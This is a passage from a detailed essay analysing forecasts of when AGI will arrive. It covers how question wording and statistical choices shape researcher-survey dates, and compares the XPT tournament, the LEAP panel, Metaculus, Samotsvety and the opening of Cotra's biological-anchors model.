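The 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Yet full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat human workers at every task should be able to take over every occupation. The gap between the two dates also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause. Respondents may think the two events are less closely connected than the definitions imply, or other differences between the questions may matter. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, came at the end of a series in which respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named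 an existing occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too.

The statistical processing is not to blame. Adamczewski published the median answers as respondents typed them, before anyone fitted a curve:

| What respondents had to give | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
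| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The gap appears however people answered. Among those who gave probabilities, the median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

The missing assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL curves. The HLMI curve stands at about 81% in 2116. To bring it down to the FAOL curve's 50%, respondents would have to believe there was roughly a 38% chance that a disaster would permanently end AI research before machines reached that level, because 62% of 81% is about 50%. Probably few of them were that pessimistic, and even if they were, the explanation fails for earlier years. With the same 38%, the FAOL curve should reach 20% when the HLMI curve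 reaches 32%, which happens before 2040, but it doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

The series of jobs is a better candidate. In 2023 the group dates for surgeons and for AI researchers both fell after the date for HLMI. The pattern was already strong in 2016, when Grace and colleagues got a 50% date for HLMI that was 45 years away, but a wait of 80 to 124 years for the job of AI researcher alone, depending on where respondents had studied. Respondents gave this single job a later date than all tasks together, even before they had to think about which job would be automated last.

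Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, without human help, later than HLMI. Each task drew only about 250 answers, so this ordering could be chance. A job may be more than its tasks, since somebody has to decide which task to do next, but that would not explain a later date for a single task. It seems more likely that a concrete, difficult example makes people think of obstacles, while the phrase "every task" does not bring the hardest task to mind. If so, the HLMI date is too early by the respondents' own judgment.

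The bias could also run the other way. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). These jobs resemble their own, so they may know the difficulties better than anyone, or they may overestimate them. A cleaner test would be to ask a random half of the FAOL group about all occupations without the preceding series, but the published results include no such comparison.

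Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extrapolated at the same pace. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This mildly supports the earlier date. The method ignores acceleration, which 60% of respondents said they had seen, so it should overstate the wait for a given area. But the median marks only when half of the areas would reach human level, which is far short of machines doing everything.

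Secondhand accounts of the survey rarely mention the later date, the one for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This is why he pools the answers to both questions, with equal weight, into a single 50% year of 2073. Pooling prevents readers from picking the date they prefer. But the pooled date is right only if the answers to the two questions are wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions, and there is no evidence that they are.

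### Naming a year or naming a probability

Under the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the fixed-years wording, they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The other questions use 50 years instead of 40. An earlier survey used 40 by mistake, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the results would stay comparable.) Each wording asks for three points on a curve of probability over time, and a perfectly consistent person would describe the same curve under both.

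In the 2023 survey, respondents who named years put the 50% point in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 is a blend of the two.

The two question formats also produce different dates for an ordinary job, so the vagueness of HLMI is not the reason for the gap. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave retail sales a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, according to Adamczewski, 2043 was later than 85% of the answers.

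Zhang and colleagues found a matching effect in 2019, reporting that the fixed-probabilities wording led to timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years wording. That figure is a regression coefficient of −0.570 on the logarithm of the number of years. Since e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57, the timelines were actually about 57% as long, or 43% shorter, which is still not far from the halving in 2023. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these regressions to add that none of the significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. That caveat matters less than usual here because the same effect appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

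Wording can affect whether opinion appears to move. Of the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, 27 answered in years. Their median wait for an even chance of HLMI went from 47 years to 40, about what one would expect if their predicted calendar date had stayed nearly the same. The other 22 gave probabilities, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. When the groups are tested separately, only the second group's change is statistically significant. The panel's 14-year shift towards later dates therefore seems to have come mostly from the people who answered in probabilities. The groups are too small for this result to be reliable, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring a trend from a single wording.

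Nobody has established why the effect occurs. One plausible reason is that a person asked to name the year when the chance reaches 90% has to accept that it will eventually get that high, while a person asked for probabilities can give a low one for every date. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two, which is sensible given the lack of evidence. However, this makes their results not directly comparable with those of a survey that used only one wording, such as Müller and Bostrom's, which asked for years.

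### From three answers to a group date

Blending the two wordings takes more than arithmetic on the raw answers, since one group gave years and the other gave probabilities. The analysts first need a complete curve for each person. Both Grace and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the cumulative gamma distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years as

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

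Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and the constant Γ(k) makes the total probability 100%. A computer fits the curve to the person's three points by searching for the values of *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a forecaster's points but usually not all three. Ines, the invented forecaster, gave 10% by 2032, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2110. The gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% in about 2089, 21 years before the date she gave. The fitting procedure can reduce that miss by matching the other two points less closely, but it can't remove it. The fit is much worse for some real respondents. One gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judges the fit extremely poor for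 more than 15% of the respondents.

The gamma curve also can't represent an answer of "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years in 2023. A respondent who thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 90% would still get a curve that passed 90%.

These faults matter less than one would expect. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the group curve hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones did not together shift the group curve far in either direction.

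#### Mean or median

The choice of average has larger effects. Suppose three people give 2035, 2050 and 2100 as the year by which they think artificial general intelligence is 50% likely. The mean is about 2062 and the median is 2050. If the last person changes 2100 to 2300, the mean rises to about 2128 and the median stays at 2050. Nobody can pull the mean as far in the other direction, because no answer can be earlier than the present.

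A few very late answers also raised the mean in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2081, against a median of 2040, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Answers of "never" must be converted to a number or excluded before a mean can be calculated, but a median can count them as later than every named date. Had Müller and Bostrom counted them that way, their median 90% year would have moved from the middle of the named dates to a later point, with about 60% of those dates before it.

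The 2023 survey shows how counting "never" as a number of years can distort the mean. Among people who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. With roughly 390 people in that group, three answers of "never" would be enough to produce that mean.

Grace and colleagues avoid this by averaging probabilities instead of years. For each year, they average every person's probability that HLMI has arrived by then. Suppose three people's probabilities for 2060 are 90%, 60% and 20%, which average 57%. If the most skeptical person decides that HLMI will never come, the 20% becomes 0% and the average falls to 50%, which is the lowest that person's answer can bring it, however late a date they give.

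However, averaging probabilities gives a small, confident minority considerable influence over the early part of the curve. Among the people who gave probabilities, the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12%, while the median was 2%. The published 10% year for FAOL, 2037, therefore depends heavily on a few people who expect it soon.

Zhang and colleagues instead take the median of everyone's *k* and, separately, the median of everyone's θ, and draw one gamma curve from the two. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts, and it is less sensitive to outliers. In their 2019 data, it made almost no difference to the 50% year but made the curve steeper, so the group looked more certain about when HLMI would arrive. Adamczewski saw much the same when he took the median probability for each year in the 2023 data. The median curve began below the mean curve and later rose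 above it. He uses the median for his headline figures but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which statisticians often recommend and which gives more weight to extreme views. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric rule gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric rule gives 1.0%. Many respondents, however, gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can move the whole group's figure to 0% or 100%. The rule works only if the analyst first replaces those answers with less extreme ones, and the result then depends heavily on the replacements. For now, the choice of average is a matter of judgment, and it affects the 10% and 90% years more than the date that headlines usually report.

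### Where respondents studied

A survey's combined date also depends on who answers. In the 2016 survey, the 50% year for HLMI was 2046 (30 years away) among respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 2090 (74 years away) among those with degrees from North America.

The regional gap was much smaller for milestones that seemed near. It was less than half a year for truck drivers, about ten years for surgeons, and 64 years for full automation. The two groups evidently had similar expectations for the next decade but disagreed about how long the harder automation would take.

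Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction three years later. They reported it as 49%, but their coefficient of −0.472 means timelines were about 38% shorter for researchers who studied in Asia than for those who studied in North America. Their warning about multiple comparisons applies here too. The 11-year difference in the 2023 survey is between Asia and all other regions combined, so it can't be used to measure how much the 44-year gap of 2016 has narrowed.

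Respondents were randomly assigned a question wording but not a region, so these figures don't show what causes the regional difference. The place of a first degree is only a rough indicator of where someone comes from, and many of the respondents who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. Those who studied in Asia may also differ from the others in specialty, employer or age. Still, the finding shows that a survey with a different regional mix could report a different date even if no researcher had changed their mind.

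### Disagreement, doubt and sampling error

How wide a forecast looks can depend on how much researchers disagree with one another, how unsure each of them is, and how much sampling error the average has. The sampling error arises because only some of the researchers who might have replied did.

Among respondents who named years in the 2023 survey, the middle 70% of answers for an even chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years away, or 2030 to 2073. Respondents do not seem to realize how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much".

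The gap between one person's 10% and 90% years reflects that person's uncertainty. The median answers were 5 years for 10% and 50 years for 90%, so a typical respondent's own uncertainty also covered several decades.

The shaded band around a group curve usually represents sampling error. To draw it, analysts pick a new sample at random from the people who answered, allowing repeats, and recompute the curve. They do this thousands of times and mark the range that contains 95% of the results. Regardless of respondents' views, having four times as many of them makes the band about half as wide.

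A group curve mixes disagreement among respondents with each respondent's own doubt, and one can't tell them apart without looking at the individual answers. If 2,000 researchers reply, half certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and half certain that it will arrive in 2100, the group curve stands at 50% in every year between. The band around it is only about two percentage points on either side, even though the two halves completely disagree. If all 2,000 had instead thought the two years equally likely, the curve would look the same.

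Opinion on FAOL is fairly close to the imaginary split. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave it a probability near zero and another gave it one near 100%. Many researchers expect full automation long before the 50% year of 2116, and many others expect it long after. Opinion on HLMI is less polarized, but a band holding 95% of the individual HLMI curves would still cover almost the whole graph, so Adamczewski shades only the middle half.

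Some of this apparent disagreement comes from how the questions were asked. Two researchers with identical views could appear far apart on the graph because one was asked for years and the other for probabilities. Adamczewski grants that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

### Whether the dates still carry information

Changes that look trivial can move a date by 17 or 69 years, so the respondents may not have had a settled view to report. Grace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that such large effects suggest that even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. They also cite an experiment on the size of the existential risk from AI, in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the question was asked.

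They reply that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor, because guesses that are too early offset those that are too late. Researchers also know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses should contain some information that averaging can reveal.

Averaging deals well with disagreement between individuals, because errors in different directions cancel out. It deals less well with the effects of wording. If a question leads nearly everyone towards earlier dates, or nearly everyone towards later ones, the error remains however many people reply. The survey of 2,778 researchers can therefore measure the average answer to each question precisely without settling which question gives more accurate dates.

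Comparisons over time hold up better, because a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next largely cancels out. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved earlier, and so did the 50% year for FAOL, by 48 years. Among the people who named years, the FAOL shift was about 38 years after trimming extreme answers, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62, and was statistically significant. The shift toward earlier dates is therefore much clearer than the dates themselves, since the same survey supports 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on the question.

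## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Respondents to the 2023 survey of researchers typically spent about 16 minutes on it and were paid the same regardless of accuracy. The organizers of forecasting tournaments and standing panels try to get better forecasts by recruiting people with good records, paying for accuracy and asking for written reasons. A standing panel can also answer the same question again a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one such tournament, the XPT, in 2022, and has surveyed its LEAP panel about once a month since June 2025. Other AGI dates come from the public forecasting site Metaculus and from a small team called Samotsvety.

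### Paying for accuracy

Payment helps only if the honest answer is also the one that pays best. For probabilities, LEAP uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ines, the invented forecaster, thinks an event has an 80% chance. If she says so, she scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen her expected score to 0.20. LEAP scores forecasts of quantities by a similar rule, which also rewards honesty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which such rules produced more accurate forecasts than no incentive.

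The XPT's organizers could not wait until 2050 to reward accurate forecasts about AGI, so for long-run questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The idea is that careful people looking at the same evidence should reach similar answers, so the best way to match them is to think carefully too. The weakness is that this method does not penalize forecasters for a mistake they all share.

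LEAP's organizers also plan to check whether the panelists who do best on questions about the next year or two hold different views about the distant future. This comparison would be useful, but it would not prove that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics.

### The 2022 tournament

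The XPT lasted four months and closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast alone at first, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Each team wrote up the main reasons for its forecasts, and the organizers gave prizes for good ones.

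Two of the tournament's questions bear directly on AGI. One asked when a single system would pass the four tests for "advanced AI". The other asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2012–13 poll, would affirm that AGI exists. The results below come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
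|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI": people answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| "Advanced AI": 50% year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| "Advanced AI": 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom: people answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Bostrom: chance by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom: chance by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom: chance by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

These groups are small. Most of the experts behind the 2046 forecast were not AI specialists, although the nine AI specialists among them gave the same year. Only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question, so if one of them had changed their answer, their median could have moved noticeably.

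Over the tournament's months of discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42% and the AI experts' spread tripled, though with five people that may mean little. Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. Both groups had the same incentives and could read each other's arguments, so the 14-year gap between their dates probably comes from how they weigh the evidence.

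### Seventy-five percent or thirteen

The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. In the follow-up survey, from November 2022 to February 2023, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Quoting only one of these figures could make superforecasters look like either believers or skeptics.

The 30 years between the two dates explain part of the gap. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 puts the Bostrom forecast at about 42% in 2070, still more than three times 13%.

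Most of the rest probably comes from the follow-up's stricter definition, which required cheap AI that could replace human labor, or an equally profound change. A system that reasons as well as a person but costs a fortune to run, or can't do physical work, might well persuade Bostrom without meeting that standard. His judgment is also one person's, and forecasters had to guess how strict he would be. (Bostrom was born in 1973, so for 2100 they were presumably treating him as a stand-in for informed opinion.)

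The two groups of respondents also differed. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered the follow-up, and at least 47 of them had not answered the Bostrom question. If those who had not answered it were more doubtful about AI, their responses would have lowered the later figure. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork. ChatGPT was released while the follow-up was running, which should, if anything, have raised the estimates.

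The follow-up answers are also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain such large differences. The experts also gave a 16% chance that annual world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% by 2070, but only a 10% chance by 2100, even though the probability can't be lower for the later date. The 13% is therefore no more trustworthy than the 75%, even though its definition is clearer. It mainly shows that many superforecasters who expected impressive AI this century did not expect it to replace human workers soon.

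### The LEAP panel

LEAP is larger and is designed to run for at least three years. In its first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Each wave has five or six questions, with background material and past data for each. The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

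Of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's recruitment lists, about 280 (7%) completed a survey. Others joined after being recommended by people already invited. Twenty-eight percent of the experts who answered the first wave had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to bring both shares close to their targets and found that the main results barely changed. This is reassuring about effective altruism in particular, but it doesn't rule out that, within each category, people with strong views on AI were more likely to join.

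Forecasts differed little among the four kinds of expert, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This is a little surprising, since people in the industry see new systems first. But only 20 of the industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to say much about what staff at those companies believe.

### The 2050 forecast, with and without its condition

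LEAP's AGI forecast comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 50% chance that they will agree by 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same probabilities, but with 2047 in place of 2050. At least 264 experts and superforecasters completed the wave, several times as many as answered the XPT's questions about AGI.

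The Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines AGI in two ways. The main text compares the system with a 90th-percentile professional and limits its cost. A footnote doesn't mention cost but sets a higher performance standard, requiring the system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The main text is probably closer to what panelists read, because it is specific enough to forecast, but the difference could change their forecasts by some years.

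Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 removes the assumption that the panel will agree before 2100. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%. The chance then reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional forecast is 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The same correction would move the superforecasters' date later than 2047, but the institute's summary does not give the other points on their curve needed to calculate the new date.

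This calculation treats the medians as if they all came from one person. The 80% and the 50% may come from different people, and the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose there are three panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

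Multiplying the medians of the two middle columns, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the median panelist gives a 24% chance of AGI by 2050. If A and B swapped their answers in the third column, the true median would be 28.5%, and if A's answer there were 50%, B's 90% and C's 30%, it would be 47.5%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact result when the panelists fall in the same order on both questions. The two orders are probably similar, since people who are confident that AGI will come this century tend to expect it sooner. The institute could find the true median by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

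At the turn of 2023, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In spring 2026, superforecasters' median answers implied about a 40% chance by 2047. The two surveys drew on different sets of people, and LEAP's definition leaves out manual work. These differences account for some of the change, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

A question that the institute has asked the same people twice gives better evidence of changing minds. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, in the eighth wave, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, and 11% lowered their forecast by more than that. The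 AGI question should become more informative when the same panelists answer it again.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The institute resolves LEAP's questions with outside data where it can. No outside measure of AGI exists, so it resolves the AGI question by asking the panel. This avoids a dispute over definitions in 2050 and makes the forecast scorable in principle, but it requires panelists to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology.

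The probability an expert gives that a panel will declare AI progress rapid can differ from the probability they give that progress will be rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows this with an example about an earlier question. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that AI progress will be rapid, a 90% chance that the panel will say so if it is, and a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly say so if it isn't. The chance that the panel declares progress rapid is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The expert could honestly answer 36% while believing that the chance of rapid progress is only 23%.

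In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid". In the report it released on 10 November 2025, the institute described this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

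A predicted vote share can differ from the probability of the outcome. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose Ines gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% will choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores predictions of the vote share by squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 30%, rather than 25%. If LEAP used absolute error, her best answer would be 10%.

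Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem that November and raised it with the Forecasting Research Institute, and titotal then helped make the case. Some panelists had evidently been confused too. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted misreading the question, which was three and a half pages long. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

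The correction fixed the description, but nobody can tell which question each person thought they were answering. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, replied that its five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. Bouchard separately objected that the "slow" scenario already assumed a lot, including AI that could handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. Panelists who expected less than that had no lower option to choose.

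The AGI question from the eighth wave avoids the worst of this problem because the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree, rather than for a share of the vote. The answers are still forecasts of when experts will recognize AGI. The institute has promised to run the panel for three years, so a panelist who names 2065 has to guess how strict a future panel of strangers will be. Experts could keep raising their standards as AI improves, in which case the dates are later than the same panelists would give for the technology itself.

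### Doubt, disagreement and the reasons behind them

Murphy and colleagues measure how much of the spread in LEAP's forecasts comes from each panelist's own doubt and how much from disagreement among them. From each person's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles they estimate a full distribution, then pool everyone's distributions into one. The variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means:

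total variance = average individual variance + variance between individuals' means

Two panelists might expect AGI in 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average individual variance is 10² = 100. Each expected date is 10 years from the group's average of 2050, so the variance between the dates is also 100. The pooled variance is 200, half from each panelist's own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, which gives a pooled standard deviation of about 14 years.

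LEAP's real panelists show almost exactly this split. Across the first three waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%. Those waves covered topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and benchmark scores, and the split varied among them. Uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variation in forecasts of the share of working hours that AI would assist in 2030, but only 41% for the share of new drug sales in 2030 that would come from AI-discovered drugs. The split could be different again for AGI dates. The method also depends on an assumption about the shape of each forecast beyond the quartiles, where much of the uncertainty about AGI lies.

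The disagreement persists partly because panelists draw opposite conclusions from the same events. Explaining a forecast for 2030, one expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. One panelist called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Another expert called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought five more could produce highly autonomous systems.

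Panelists who expect slower change often point to bottlenecks. One compared the economy to shipping, where a narrow canal that was once a minor nuisance becomes very expensive if trade grows enormously. Similarly, AI could speed up most steps of a job, but the few it can't do would still limit how quickly the job gets done, and many of those steps may go unnoticed until the others are fast. Others mention a shortage of good training data or the failed predictions of company leaders. Panelists who expect faster change cite the scale of investment and the competition for talent.

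The XPT's teams had made many of the same points in 2022. Those that gave early dates thought larger models and more computing power might be enough, without another theoretical breakthrough. Those that gave late dates thought AGI would need such a breakthrough, or that the last part of the problem would be the hardest. Some of them cited about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. Teams noted that war could delay AGI by halting research or hasten it by starting an arms race.

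Forecasters in the tournament based some of their arguments on other people's forecasts. One team, in a summary that Hadshar quotes among the arguments for early dates, cited a Metaculus date for AGI that had moved 15 years earlier within months, Cotra's revised dates and the 2022 survey of researchers. Another argument in the tournament was that Metaculus is too optimistic about AI. When forecasters rely on one another in this way, agreement among their dates is weaker evidence than it seems, and a revision by one group can spread to the rest without any new facts about AI.

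### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time, so its dates change much faster than a survey's. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) is the question people usually quote. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, a single system has to meet four conditions, covering a Turing test, robotics, general knowledge and programming. Anthony (2020) posted an easier version seven months earlier, for a "weakly general" system that needs no robot body.

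| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

According to Hadshar, the XPT's four tests are harder than the easier Metaculus question and easier than the harder one. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus users therefore expected something like "advanced AI" between 2028 and 2040, at least 20 years before the superforecasters' date of 2060. The definitions can't explain this gap, since the superforecasters gave a later date than Metaculus users gave for the harder question, even though the XPT's tests are easier.

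In late October 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the harder question ran from October 2028 to June 2045. In the second half of 2026, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The early end had moved about seven months earlier, and the late end almost nine years earlier. Users had mostly stopped forecasting late dates, but they had not become much more confident that AGI was imminent.

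Metaculus dates can also be too early. The median for the easier question was once January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. January 2026 has passed, and the median is now in 2027.

Metaculus's 2030 date and LEAP's 2050 date are both 2026 forecasts for what each calls AGI. The forecasters differ, since the Metaculus date comes from about 1,900 self-selected users, but the definitions of AGI differ more. A system could meet Barnett's four conditions and still fail at most professional jobs, whereas LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus users do not seem to expect their AGI to end ordinary economic life. On a related question, which only 35 people had answered, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. That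 would be extraordinary growth, but it is about half the rate the XPT's organizers used to define transformative AI.

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions. Eight of them published individual AGI dates in January 2023, after the research group Epoch asked for an update (Samotsvety, 2023). They defined AGI as a system that can pass, under hostile questioning, for a person who has more general knowledge than 95% of people and can consult experts. They admitted that people might still be able to tell such a system from a human long after it had become economically powerful, and told one another to follow the spirit of the definition.

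The eight members gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The years by which they gave it a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041, slightly earlier than the 2043 that Grace and colleagues list for the group. The average year for a 90% chance was 2164, excluding two members who thought the chance would never reach 90% because a catastrophe might prevent AGI.

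Samotsvety's estimate had risen quickly. In its previous public forecast, the team gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. A straight line between its new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% for the same date. The members attributed the change to spending more time on the arguments and using the latest systems. They also relied less on general statistical rules about how often long-sought technologies arrive, and more on thinking through AI progress year by year. They judged AGI by 2030 to be roughly 20% more likely if there was no war over Taiwan.

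Samotsvety warned that its record comes mostly from questions settled within 12 months, and that members especially interested in AI may have been the most likely to take part. The XPT's superforecasters also had strong short-range records. Less than three months before Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 under its own definition, they had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by that year. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts and the difference in wording may explain some of the gap, but forecasters with good short-range records still seem able to reach very different views about AGI. Such records may not even prevent surprises at short range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI benchmark scores outpaced most LEAP panelists' near-term expectations in late 2025.

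## Models that calculate a date

LEAP's panelists give written reasons for their forecasts, but the reasons rarely show how they got from the evidence to a particular year. A few researchers have tried to calculate the year instead. They state their inputs, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how much the date changes.

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best known of these calculations, a draft report on "biological anchors", for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, which she described in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

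### Biological anchors

Cotra had to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and how much a developer could buy each year. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, where general intelligence already exists.

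| Anchor | What it compares training with |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything one human brain computes between birth and adulthood |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network about as powerful as a brain on examples that last seconds, hours or days, or months or years |
| Genome | Training a network that matches the brain's speed but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes |
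| Evolution | Everything all animals' nervous systems have computed since they first evolved |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are each calculated by simple multiplication. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so the lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times as much as GPT-3's training. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. It counts only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that including all other animals would barely change the total.

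The neural network anchors need another step, because artificial networks learn from a great many examples:

training computation = computation per second × seconds per example × number of examples

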